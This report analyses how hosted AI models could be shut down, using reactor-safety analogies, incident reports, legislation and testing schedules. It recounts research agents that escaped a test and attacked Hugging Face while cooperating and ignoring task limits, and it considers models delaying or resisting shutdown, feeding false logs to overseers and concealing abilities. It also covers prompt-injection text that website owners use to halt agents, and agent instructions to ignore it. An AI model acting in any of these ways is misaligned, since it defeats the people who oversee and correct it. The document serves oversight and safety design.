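The tested AI must leave the inner enclosure immediately and press the button, and the developers must then stop building stronger AIs. If all this holds for every dangerous *c*, nobody builds a dangerous AI, because a weaker one will already have pressed the button. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". Developers might overlook a dangerous ability, or abilities might jump from below *a* to above *c* between one model and the next. Developers might also respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner enclosure and trying again.

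The July incident is a reason to doubt that the AI would press the button. Agents reached a public website more than three days before they first obtained data from Hugging Face's internal systems. If such a visit had let them shut themselves down, and they had wanted to, the attack might never have happened. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. A developer could not count on agents that disregarded those limits to follow an instruction to seek shutdown. Conitzer similarly warns that an AI trained to finish every task might delay its shutdown until it had finished them.

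METR reports that the agents also worked as a group and reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Conitzer's proof describes the abilities of one AI, so developers would have to apply it to what a group of copies could do together. Conitzer also worries that an AI might delay its own shutdown to help similar AIs reach theirs. He admits that this may sound fanciful, but the agents in July did take risks for one another.

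A hosted service would face a further problem because it runs many copies of a model. A button that stops only the copy that presses it leaves the others running, while one that stops every copy lets a single session cause an outage for everyone. In a service with 10 million sessions a day, a one-in-10-million chance of causing an outage in each session would mean about one outage a day. A model whose goal was to be shut down might also misbehave on purpose to set off alarms that lead staff to stop it. Conitzer suggests promising the AI a shutdown in return for good work, which would reduce that incentive only if the AI believed the promise.

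The website that shuts down its visitor depends less on the AI's cooperation. A developer could extend the idea by automatically stopping any supposedly isolated agent that reaches an outside address. The July agents sent their requests through the package server, so the monitoring would have to trace traffic through shared services back to the agent that caused it. This is difficult but ordinary network security work, and the method would work even on a model inclined to avoid shutdown.

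## Triggering a shutdown from outside the developer's systems

Reactor designers assume that fire or smoke may force operators out of the control room. Criterion 19 of the US design criteria therefore requires equipment elsewhere in the plant that can shut the reactor down promptly and keep it safe while it is still hot. Operators must also be able to use that equipment to cool the reactor fully later. Plants usually meet these requirements with a remote shutdown panel, a smaller set of gauges and switches in another room.

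Operators normally scram the reactor before they leave the control room, so they use the panel mostly for later tasks, such as running the feedwater pumps and watching the pressure. Transfer switches disconnect the control room's wiring so that a short circuit caused by a fire there can't stop a pump or close a valve. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant who was using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the foam around some cables near the control room. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, and operators lost control of much of the cooling equipment. The NRC later required plants to keep a means of shutdown that one such fire could not disable.

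If the scram switches in the control room fail, someone can walk to the trip breakers and open them by hand. Operators can also switch off the generators that supply the rods' magnets. Neither method needs the sensors, the voting logic or the control room.

The equivalent for a hosted AI service would be an out-of-band stop that works without the developer's network, login system or control plane.

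### Two companies that lost access to their own systems

On October 4, 2021, Facebook engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to check the capacity of the network that links the company's data centers. According to Facebook's engineering report, the command disconnected all the data centers, and the program that should have blocked the command had a bug.

Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into internet addresses, were still running. But they withdrew their routes from the internet whenever they lost contact with the data centers, because that usually meant their own connection was bad. This time they all withdrew their routes at once, and for about six hours almost nobody could reach Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

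The engineers could not reach the data centers over the normal network, and the out-of-band network was down too. Many of their internal tools also needed DNS. Facebook had to send people to the sites, where security measures delayed them. The routers were hard to modify even with physical access.

OpenAI had a similar problem on December 11, 2024. According to its incident report, a new monitoring program made every machine in a Kubernetes cluster send demanding queries to the cluster's control plane. The program had caused no trouble in a test cluster, but the load grew with cluster size, and the control planes of most of OpenAI's large clusters failed. Engineers found the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the program, and it was too overloaded to respond. They shrank the clusters, blocked other traffic to the control planes and gave them more capacity until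 they regained access. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were down or badly degraded for more than four hours.

Cached server addresses kept the services working for a while after the Kubernetes control planes began to fail. If staff had needed to stop a model then, a command sent through the control planes might have failed while the model kept answering users. OpenAI promised to build a "break-glass" route into the control plane that would work under any load.

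Both companies urgently needed access and did not have it, though neither was trying to stop a dangerous model. Facebook had built a separate access route, but it failed along with the main one. Sending people to the site worked, but slowly. A developer that relies on hand-operated breakers would need someone near them at all hours, with a key and permission to use it.

### The ladder in the Brown University study

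In a study of electrical shutdown from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in order of escalation. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the costliest and least precise response.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
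| 2. Disconnect voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer or cloud company | The AI has credentials that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-center operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its systems |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges and site operators | Someone misses a connection, or the legal powers do not fit |
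| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The higher-numbered rungs matter only when the earlier ones fail. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the AI has turned the developer's monitoring and credentials against it, or nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. They point out that a capable AI could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. The four failures could then occur together, much as several reactor channels can fail from a common cause.

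The study's main example is an agent that a mid-sized company builds for commercial hacking. The company licenses a model from a developer, trains it further and runs it in rented data-center space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the company false logs. The developer cannot stop the agent because the license gives it no control over the modified model or the machines.

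Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough in a case like this. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically need a court order, which takes time. This legal conclusion concerns a moderate emergency. The researchers accept that officials might disregard these obstacles if civilization were at risk. The conclusion also does not apply to a data-center operator that is willing to open its own breakers.

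Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a runaway agent are smaller, more numerous and harder to notice than the ones that train models. A power cut would not stop an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can issue the order.

### Companies that could act without the developer

#### The cloud company

A cloud company can carry out the most precise shutdown, but only where it runs the model itself. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, AWS can refuse requests for a specific model without the developer's help.

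Developers also rent cloud machines and install their own software on them. The cloud company knows which machines a developer is renting but may not know which model is on each one. It can suspend the developer's whole account, but this would also stop the developer's harmless models. If the developer owns the data center, there may be no cloud company to ask for a shutdown.

Cloud companies are not entirely independent of developers either. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would lose money by stopping a partner's main product on weak evidence. That might make them slow to act without the developer's agreement.

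#### The data-center operator

Many AI companies rent space in other companies' buildings. The building's operator controls the electrical panels and can cut power to one customer's racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Many computer rooms also have an emergency power-off button, intended for fires, that disconnects both the batteries and the outside supply. This button needs no software or password and is a data center's closest equivalent to a reactor's trip breakers.

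A data center operator usually knows which customer owns a rack but not what is running on it. The operator could also face a claim for damages if it acts on a mistaken report. A developer could address both problems beforehand with a contract that identifies the racks to shut down, lists the people outside the company who may order a shutdown, and protects the operator if it follows their orders in good faith. Those people could then order a shutdown without approval from the developer or a judge.

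If the developer owns the building, its employees operate the breakers. They can still cut the power when the company's software has failed or an intruder controls it, but not if management has told them to keep the model running.

#### The network carriers

Facebook's outage was in effect an accidental network disconnection. The company's routes disappeared from the internet within minutes, and users everywhere lost the service while the servers kept running.

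Carriers would find it harder to do this on purpose. A large data center has connections from several companies, and, as Colgan and colleagues note, missing any one of them leaves the AI connected. Carriers can see the addresses on the traffic they carry, but encryption hides the contents, so they can't single out one model's replies. Blocking an address that several services share cuts off all of them.

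A disconnection also has to cover the private lines between a company's own data centers, or an agent could leave through another site.

#### The electricity supply

Data centers are designed to keep running when they lose grid power. *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*, a newsletter from the design company ZURB, describes what happened when a power line outside Washington went down. Data centers drawing 3.1 gigawatts, about as much as three large reactors produce, switched to backup power within about 30 seconds. The switch would hardly have affected the servers, but it disturbed the grid, and lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago.

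If officials cut a data center's grid power, batteries run the servers for the few minutes it takes to start the diesel generators. The generators often have enough fuel for a day or two, and trucks can bring more. An agent working at the pace of those that broke into Hugging Face, five actions a minute, could take 14,400 actions during 48 hours on backup power. Officials would therefore also have to stop the generators and the fuel deliveries, which requires access to the site. With that access, they could open the breakers next to the servers and would not need to cut the grid supply.

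The flickering lights also suggest a risk that Colgan and colleagues' ladder doesn't include. Grid operators have to balance supply and demand from second to second, so if officials disconnected many large data centers at once, the sudden drop in demand could disturb the supply to everyone else.

#### Chips that need a license

A last possibility is to build the shutdown mechanism into the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington policy research group, proposed that advanced AI chips contain a protected module that checks for a digitally signed license. The license would expire after a set period, and a chip that did not get a new one would stop working or slow down. The main purpose was to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would not get its license renewed.

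This is a lease on the chip instead of on the model. The developer could not override it from its own control plane, and it would work even in a data center the developer owned. But a license that lasts months would expire too late to help in an emergency, and one that lasts a minute, like the keep-alive signal Nitzberg suggested to Hall, would shut down data centers whenever a fault kept the issuer from renewing it. Licenses also would not stop chips already in use that lack a suitable module, or chips whose owner is skilled enough to disable the module.

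CNAS noted that existing chips have many of the necessary parts, though these would need better protection against tampering. Nvidia, the main chipmaker, publicly rejected kill switches in its chips in August 2025, arguing that hackers would find and exploit them. That December it described optional software that lets a data center's owner monitor its chips, including their location, but not turn them off remotely. Even that software could help, because someone has to find the right machines before using any of these routes.

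### Stopping an agent with text on a web page

Someone with no access to the model or its servers may still control something the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tests whether a website owner can halt a malicious agent by adding text to a page. Its benchmark, KillBench, has 550 prompts for harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data, harassing people or looking for security flaws in a site, and 250 harmless tasks to show how the same text affects legitimate agents.

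The stop signal was always on the second page the agent opened, so any agent that had not already refused the task would see it. There were four kinds of text:

- a hidden command to stop, in the style hackers use to hijack agents
- a legal notice that cited computer-misuse laws
- a string of characters that a computer had optimized to trigger a refusal
- AutoGuard, a hidden passage chosen by an automated search to convince the model that its task was illegitimate

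Lee and colleagues tested these four methods on ordinary agents, agents that could see images, agents with standing instructions to ignore stop signals, and an "uncensored" model without its safety training. Excluding runs in which the agent refused before it saw the text, AutoGuard halted an average of 47 percent of runs, the stop command 46 percent, the legal notice 23 percent, and the optimized characters 4 percent. Results differed greatly between models. AutoGuard's best result was 98 percent, with a version of Grok-4.3 that could see images, while the four methods averaged 9 percent on Gemma 4.

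AutoGuard's average success rate fell to 16 percent when the agent had instructions to ignore such signals, which a criminal can add in a minute. AutoGuard stopped the uncensored model 39 percent of the time, more often than one might expect, but the legal notice had almost no effect on that model.

Harmless agents stopped too. These are the results for GPT-5.2, the only model on which Lee and colleagues ran the harmless tasks:

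| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted by the text | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Hidden stop command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimized characters | 6.1% | 48.4% |

If 100,000 agents visited a website and one in 1,000 were malicious, AutoGuard would, at these rates, halt about 50 of the 100 malicious agents and spoil about 56,600 harmless tasks, or more than 1,100 for every malicious agent it stopped. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms and bulk downloads. Fewer harmless agents visit those pages, so fewer harmless tasks would be spoiled.

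Even the halting rates are optimistic. A real agent might never open the page containing the text, or might drop that part of the page before the model reads it. Each figure also comes from a single run. The method works by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. Criminals use prompt injection too, so AI companies are trying to make their models immune to it, and every success would weaken this kind of switch. A website owner under attack might still try the method because it takes almost no effort, but it can't be relied on to stop a persistent agent.

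### The AI Kill Switch Act

Governments could order a shutdown from outside, and a company may comply by cutting off all its customers, as happened after the June export order. The most detailed US proposal for a general power to order such shutdowns is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026.

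The bill applies to AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system or a product containing one, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Both the developer of a popular model and a cloud company that resells it could meet this test, but a landlord, telecom carrier or electric utility would not.

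Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring graded responses when there is a credible risk of an incident. A company might slow the model down, limit its computing power, disable one of its abilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

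#### What allows the government to order a stop

The department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
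- concealment by the AI of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the AI pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Loss of control is defined much more vaguely than the thresholds for deaths and damage, which are high and fairly clear, and it has no minimum harm. Models often do things their developers didn't intend, and an official could stretch the definition to cover a coding agent that changes a safety setting without permission. The order must be proportionate, which limits what the department could demand in a minor case, but under the bill the department decides what is proportionate.

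A company that receives an order must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn users as far as it can. It must then confirm that it has complied, and the department must check this by audit, inspection or similar means. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. A request to reconsider does not suspend the order, and it fails if the department doesn't answer within five days.

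The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the larger fine would be almost 15 times that income. For a company earning $50 billion a year from its model, it would be about 15 percent of daily income. A very large company could afford to defy an order for some time, although the government could also ask a court to intervene.

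#### Whether it would have applied in July

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes this mismatch and adds that the bill is about systems that companies offer to others, while the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released.

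Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which no longer describes agents that have reached the internet and are attacking another company. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion still applied. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents, which may be why it fits the incident so badly. A small amendment could fix this by ending the exclusion when an AI leaves the test environment.

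Another weakness is the reporting deadline, which would give companies 15 days after learning of an incident. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on July 20, so it could have reported as late as August 4, six days after it shut down the last checkpoint it found. OpenAI disclosed the breach much sooner, but a government that wants to order an emergency stop needs to be told within hours.

H.R. 9917 would also rely on the company's own controls. Homeland Security would send an order and the company would carry it out, because the government would have no switch of its own. The threat of a fine can make an unwilling company comply, but the order fails if the company has lost control of its systems, which is one of the situations the bill is meant for. Colgan and colleagues make a similar criticism of current proposals in general, which they say concentrate on who should decide to stop an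 AI and neglect how anyone would do it.

### The politics and the objections

In late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. By then Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat and his party will hold the majority, so the idea is likely to return.

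A Senate bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, takes a lighter approach. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but leave its use to the company. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul thought an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for tools that analyze prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported the day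 before that senators expected none of the pending AI bills to move.

Paul's objection is weaker against H.R. 9917, whose cost and revenue thresholds would exclude almost any specialized medical program. Such a program could still stop working if the government ordered a company to shut down a large model that the program relied on.

California had the same argument in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of every copy they controlled. It would also have required them to consider the effect on critical infrastructure before using it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. H.R. 9917 has similar thresholds and would face the same complaint, since a cheaper model with access to a power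 grid's controls could do more immediate harm than an expensive one that answers homework questions.

The House is also considering whether states may write such rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would stop states from adding obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's description of the bill does not list shutdown among these areas, but a state would have trouble enforcing a shutdown rule if it could not require incident reports. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one.

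Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier asked in Lawfare who may use a kill switch, what it turns off and when. H.R. 9917 partly answers these questions. It gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, and allows orders that range from slowing one model to shutting it down completely. The bill is least clear about when the Secretary may issue an order. A government that wanted to punish a company for political reasons could call an embarrassing failure a loss of control, and the order would take effect before any judge had seen it.

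A short time limit would reduce that danger without delaying a shutdown in a real emergency. An order could lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a court extended it. The company would still have to stop at once, but officials would need to show their evidence within three days.

### How much else each route stops

The more independent a shutdown route is of the developer, the less its user tends to know about which machines run the model. Suppose a cloud data center has 10,000 servers, of which 2,000 run the dangerous model, 3,000 run the developer's other models, and 5,000 belong to other customers.

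| Route | Servers affected | Share running the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company refuses a model that it runs itself | 2,000 | 100% |
| Cloud company suspends the developer's account | 5,000 | 40% |
| License issuer refuses all the developer's chips | 5,000 | 40% |
| Site operator opens the main breakers | 10,000 | 20% |
| Carriers cut every connection to the site | 10,000, which keep running | 20% |
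| Utility cuts the grid supply | 10,000, when the backup power runs out | 20% or less |

Of these, a cloud company's refusal and the site's breakers are the most useful today. Neither needs the developer's software, and both can take effect within minutes if the staff on duty are willing to act. The network route is slower to arrange and leaves the model running. Cutting the grid supply is too slow to count as an emergency stop, and nobody yet has chip licenses that could serve as one.

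The breakers could be made more selective. If the developer kept its most capable model on separate racks with their own electrical panel, the site operator could cut power to those 2,000 servers and leave the other 8,000 on. The developer would lose some flexibility in assigning models to free servers. It would also have to give the operator a paper list of the racks, since the operator is most likely to need it when the developer's own systems are out of reach.

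## Testing the switch and restarting afterwards

A shutdown system that has failed can look just like one that works. A reactor channel that loses power votes to trip at once, but a breaker with a dry latch shows no fault until somebody tries to open it. Staff therefore have to test each part by operating it, often enough that a fault doesn't go unnoticed for long.

### How long a fault stays hidden

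Suppose a part develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year, and staff test it every *T* years and repair whatever they find. Right after a test, the chance that the part is broken is close to zero. It rises almost steadily to about λ*T* just before the next test, so the average is half of that:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × *T* / 2

For a part with 0.1 hidden faults a year, or one every ten years, this gives:

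| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One day | 0.01% |
| One month | 0.4% |
| Three months | 1.3% |
| One year | 5% |

Frequent testing can make a part less available, because the part may be unable to do its job during the test. If each test takes the part out of service for four hours, monthly tests make it unavailable for 48 hours a year, or about 0.5 percent of the time. That exceeds the 0.4 percent from hidden faults. The best interval for this part is about five weeks, and weekly tests would leave it unavailable for more of the time than quarterly ones.

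When there are several channels, spreading out their tests helps staff find a shared fault sooner. If staff test each of four channels once a quarter, on evenly spaced dates, they test one about every 23 days. A fault that affects all four then lasts about 11 days on average before someone finds it, compared with 46 days if they test all four on the same day. The benefit depends on staff checking the other three channels after they find a fault in one.

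### Testing a reactor while it runs

Staff at a Westinghouse plant can test most of the protection system without stopping the reactor, by working on one piece at a time:

1. Operators regularly compare the readings of the channels that measure the same quantity. A frozen sensor will eventually disagree with the others.
2. Technicians take one channel out of the vote, replace its sensor signal with an artificial one, and raise that signal until the bistable trips. They then check the trip point against the allowable value.
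3. They feed combinations of votes into the logic of one train and check that it calls for a trip when it should.
4. They open a real trip breaker, with a bypass breaker carrying the current to the rods.
5. During a refueling outage, they calibrate the sensors, then drop the rods and time the fall. The limit is typically between two and three seconds.

The tests have to overlap, so that each one includes the point where the previous one ended. One plant's procedures include a channel test every 31 days, a separate test of the two trip devices in each breaker, and a response-time test. Gaps are easy to miss. In the Westinghouse design, contacts on the trip breakers signal to other safety equipment that the reactor has tripped. The test procedures covered those contacts except when the bypass breakers were in use, so staff later had to add a test for that condition.

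A bypass breaker gives the current a second path around a main breaker. With the bypass closed, technicians can open the main breaker without dropping the rods. During the test, the plant relies on the other train to drop the rods, so staff may bypass only one train at a time and only for a limited period.

Two devices that back each other up need separate tests, since either one can open the breaker and hide a fault in the other. After reviewing the changes made to Westinghouse breakers after Salem, NRC staff concluded that plants should test the undervoltage device and the shunt trip independently during operation. They also wanted a separate test of the manual switch contacts at each refueling outage.

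#### Trip or bypass

Technicians can leave the channel under test in trip or in bypass. Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), a fact sheet from a company that sells the test equipment, notes that many plants now use bypass. With the 1 percent failure and false-alarm probabilities used earlier for each channel, the choice changes a two-out-of-four vote as follows:

| State of the four channels | Votes still needed | Failure on demand | Spurious trip |
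|---|---|---|---|
| All in service | 2 of 4 | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |
| One in trip | 1 of 3 | 0.000001 | 0.03 |
| One in bypass | 2 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| One in trip, another in bypass | 1 of 2 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Two in bypass | 2 of 2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

Putting a channel in trip for testing makes a failed scram slightly less likely, but any mistake or stray signal in another channel then shuts down the plant. Bypassing the channel instead removes most of the risk of an unneeded shutdown but weakens the protection for a few hours. If each channel spends 16 hours a year in bypass, the average probability of failure on demand rises from about 4 in a million to about 6 in a million.

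When one channel is already broken, technicians leave it in trip and bypass the next channel they test, because putting both in trip would scram the reactor.

Westinghouse plant owners asked in 1983 to test channels quarterly instead of monthly, and to do it in bypass. According to the estimates in NRC's *Issue 112*, the system would fail about 4 more times in 10 million demands, which is under 2 percent of the failure probability Eide and colleagues later calculated. The estimated risk of core damage from failed scrams would rise by 5 in 100 million per reactor-year, while the risk from needless trips would fall by 7 in 100 million. A needless trip carries some risk because the plant then depends on its cooling equipment.

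The net change is too small to matter, but the channel tests had taken 3,120 hours of work per reactor each year. Quarterly testing would remove about two-thirds of that work. The NRC valued the savings at $160 million over the remaining life of 61 reactors and accepted quarterly testing.

### Testing an AI service's switch

An AI service runs many copies of the same model, so engineers can test the shutdown by actually stopping one copy while the others handle requests. Operators of boiling water reactors do a similar test when they scram a single control rod at power to time its insertion.

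The service needs spare capacity to test the switch by stopping a region. With six equal regions running at 70 percent of capacity, stopping one raises the others to 84 percent. With only two regions at the same load, stopping one would require the other to run at 140 percent of capacity, so engineers would have to stop part of a region instead.

A possible schedule, with illustrative intervals, is:

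| Test | Interval | What it exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Send a real stop order to one copy | Daily | The issuer, the signature check and the server's response |
| Cut a few servers off from the issuers | Weekly | The expiry of their leases |
| Stop one region | Monthly | The cluster manager, the traffic routing and the spare capacity |
| Send a stop order to each partner cloud | Quarterly | The partner's contacts, controls and reporting |
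| Open the breakers for one row of racks | Yearly | The route that needs no software |

The test order has to go through the real issuer and end a real server program. A simulation that logs "model would have stopped" never stops the program, which is the step most likely to fail. Feldgoise and colleagues list "How will the intervention be evaluated and verified?" among the questions to settle when ordering a shutdown, and a company could use the times measured in these tests to answer it.

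Engineers should test the gateway block and the lease separately, as with the two devices in a trip breaker. If they use both at once, the closed gateway will hide a server that keeps running after its lease expires.

The provider needs to rehearse shutdowns on partner clouds by giving an actual order. It could deploy a small test model on Bedrock or Vertex AI, then ask the partner to remove it, without telling the partner's staff in advance when the request will come. This checks whether the telephone number is right and whether somebody on duty has the authority to act, but not whether the partner can remove a model that runs on thousands of servers.

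Engineers also have to deliberately cause failures in the shutdown system. They can make an issuer stop answering, send an unreadable lease, or turn off the login system and ask staff to stop a region without it. If leases last 15 minutes and are renewed every minute, a 10-minute interruption in renewals should have no effect on users, and a 20-minute one should stop every affected server. Stopping too early is a fault, as is failing to stop, because it causes outages.

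A bypass that staff forget to remove after a test is as bad as a broken channel. If engineers exempt some servers from lease checks during a test, the exemption should expire automatically after a few hours and stay visible to the staff on duty.

Scheduled tests suit parts that wear out, but software mostly breaks when somebody changes it, so the stop also needs a test after each change. Suppose a company makes 20 relevant changes a month and one in 1,000 disables the stop. That is 0.24 hidden faults a year. The chance that the stop fails when needed then averages 1 percent with monthly tests and 0.03 percent with daily ones. Reactor owners have a comparable duty. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), known as Generic Letter 83-28, made testing after maintenance one of its four areas of action.

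### Shutting everything down for practice

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that every advanced AI service shut down completely for five minutes twice a year. Companies that don't take part would face penalties. The model for this is the Moscow–Washington hotline, which operators test every hour.

Testing a hotline interrupts nobody, so the comparison is little help in estimating how disruptive a shutdown test would be. In a service where 10 million sessions start each day, a five-minute shutdown would affect about 35,000 of them. The larger risk is that the service doesn't come back promptly. McEachran advises businesses to plan for a shutdown, and a drill on a known date would at least give them a reason to do it.

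A full drill, in which engineers stop every known copy of the model, can reveal faults that partial tests can't. When engineers stop only one region, customers' software switches to another, so the test doesn't show how that software behaves when no region is available. A full drill can also reveal that the company's own staff depend on the model without realizing it, perhaps for summaries of the alerts they need during an emergency. If replies continue after every known copy is off, they must come from a copy missing from the company's list.

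These faults can dominate the total. Assume again 0.1 hidden faults a year, and that monthly partial tests can detect 90 percent of them. If nobody stops the whole service for ten years, the average failure probability is:

0.9 × 0.1 × (1/12) / 2 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 / 2 ≈ 5.4 percent

With a full stop every six months, it falls to about 0.6 percent. The 90 percent figure is a guess, but even a small share of undetectable faults adds up over ten years.

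A five-minute drill is too short to test everything it should, though. A long reply can run for 43 minutes, and a server that missed the stop order could keep running on a 15-minute lease until the drill ended. Stopping every company at once also removes the fallback that customers would have in most real incidents, so it makes sense only as practice for an industry-wide emergency.

A company could get most of the benefit of a full shutdown test by stopping one model on every route for an hour while an older model takes over. Retiring a model is an easy opportunity to test because developers withdraw old models anyway. They could do it through the emergency path, warning customers but not the engineers on duty. Few people use a model by then, so this would reveal forgotten copies and broken controls but would not test the service under a heavy load.

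### What developers have tested so far

No AI developer appears to have published the results of a planned shutdown test of a hosted model. The best public evidence is a company survey in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute asked companies whether they had tested a worldwide rollback to an earlier model within the past 12 months, and whether they had held a live emergency drill.

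Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) shows the same pattern. Only the Chinese company Z.ai selected both options, and it gave no details. OpenAI cited a real event, its 2025 withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. Anthropic referred to its published policies, and the index shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta.

Even a successful rollback is weaker evidence than a shutdown test, because the service stays up while one version replaces another, and the survey's time limit for a rollback was 12 hours.

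Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others privately rehearse their decisions for scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, power or communications. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but they don't test whether the servers would shut down.

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was the closest thing to a public full-scale test of shutting down a hosted AI service. OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis* repeats a New York Times report that the company had less than 90 minutes to take down its newest AI. The order behind the withdrawal covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic stopped the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to apply the restriction immediately, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys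 Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*. Rehearsing a narrow order like this one could have exposed the missing control beforehand.

There also seems to be no legal duty to run such a test. U.S. House bill H.R. 9917 would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model, but it does not mention drills, and the government would check compliance only after an emergency order. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of finding it. That removes one reason for companies to avoid looking for faults, but 30 days is a long time to be without a switch. By comparison, the 1983 proposal allowed a single broken channel at a Westinghouse plant to stay untripped for six hours, with three others still working.

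Since August 2, the European Commission has had the power to order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model from the EU market, The Next Web reports. This power doesn't by itself require anyone to practice a withdrawal.

### The review before a restart

Generic Letter 83-28 also requires staff at US plants to understand why a reactor tripped and how its safety equipment responded before they restart it after an unplanned shutdown. Salem's review after the first failed scram had neglected the equipment.

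Each plant had to write down its criteria for a safe restart, who would perform the review and what qualifications they needed. It also had to say when an event needed an independent assessment and how staff would preserve the evidence. A separate item covered the recorders, because reviewers can't establish that a breaker opened late without a precise record of the timing of each event. In 1984, one utility filed a 24-page scram review procedure.

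If the cause is clear and everything worked, the plant's own managers can normally approve the restart. If the reactor exceeded a safety limit, US regulations require the NRC to authorize it. The agency was also closely involved after Salem. NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* lists four equipment issues, three operator issues and nine management issues to resolve, so repairing the breakers was a small part of the work.

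An AI company could adopt the same two-part review. The records of when each route stopped would show whether the switch worked and whether any copy kept running after the order. Investigators should also look for what the model left behind, such as accounts, scheduled tasks and stolen keys. In July, OpenAI quickly brought its rebuilt package server back, which shows the danger of repairing the damage before understanding the behavior that caused it.

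People who fall behind on their targets while the model is off should not be the ones who approve its restart. Restarting a model after a serious incident should require at least two people, including someone from outside the product team. For a false alarm with a known cause, a short review should be enough, because staff would hesitate to use the switch if every needless stop led to a week of meetings.

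When a government orders a shutdown, the company also needs to know what would end it. H.R. 9917 lets a company argue through reconsideration and appeal that the order was wrong. It has no procedure for a company to show that the danger behind a justified order has since passed.

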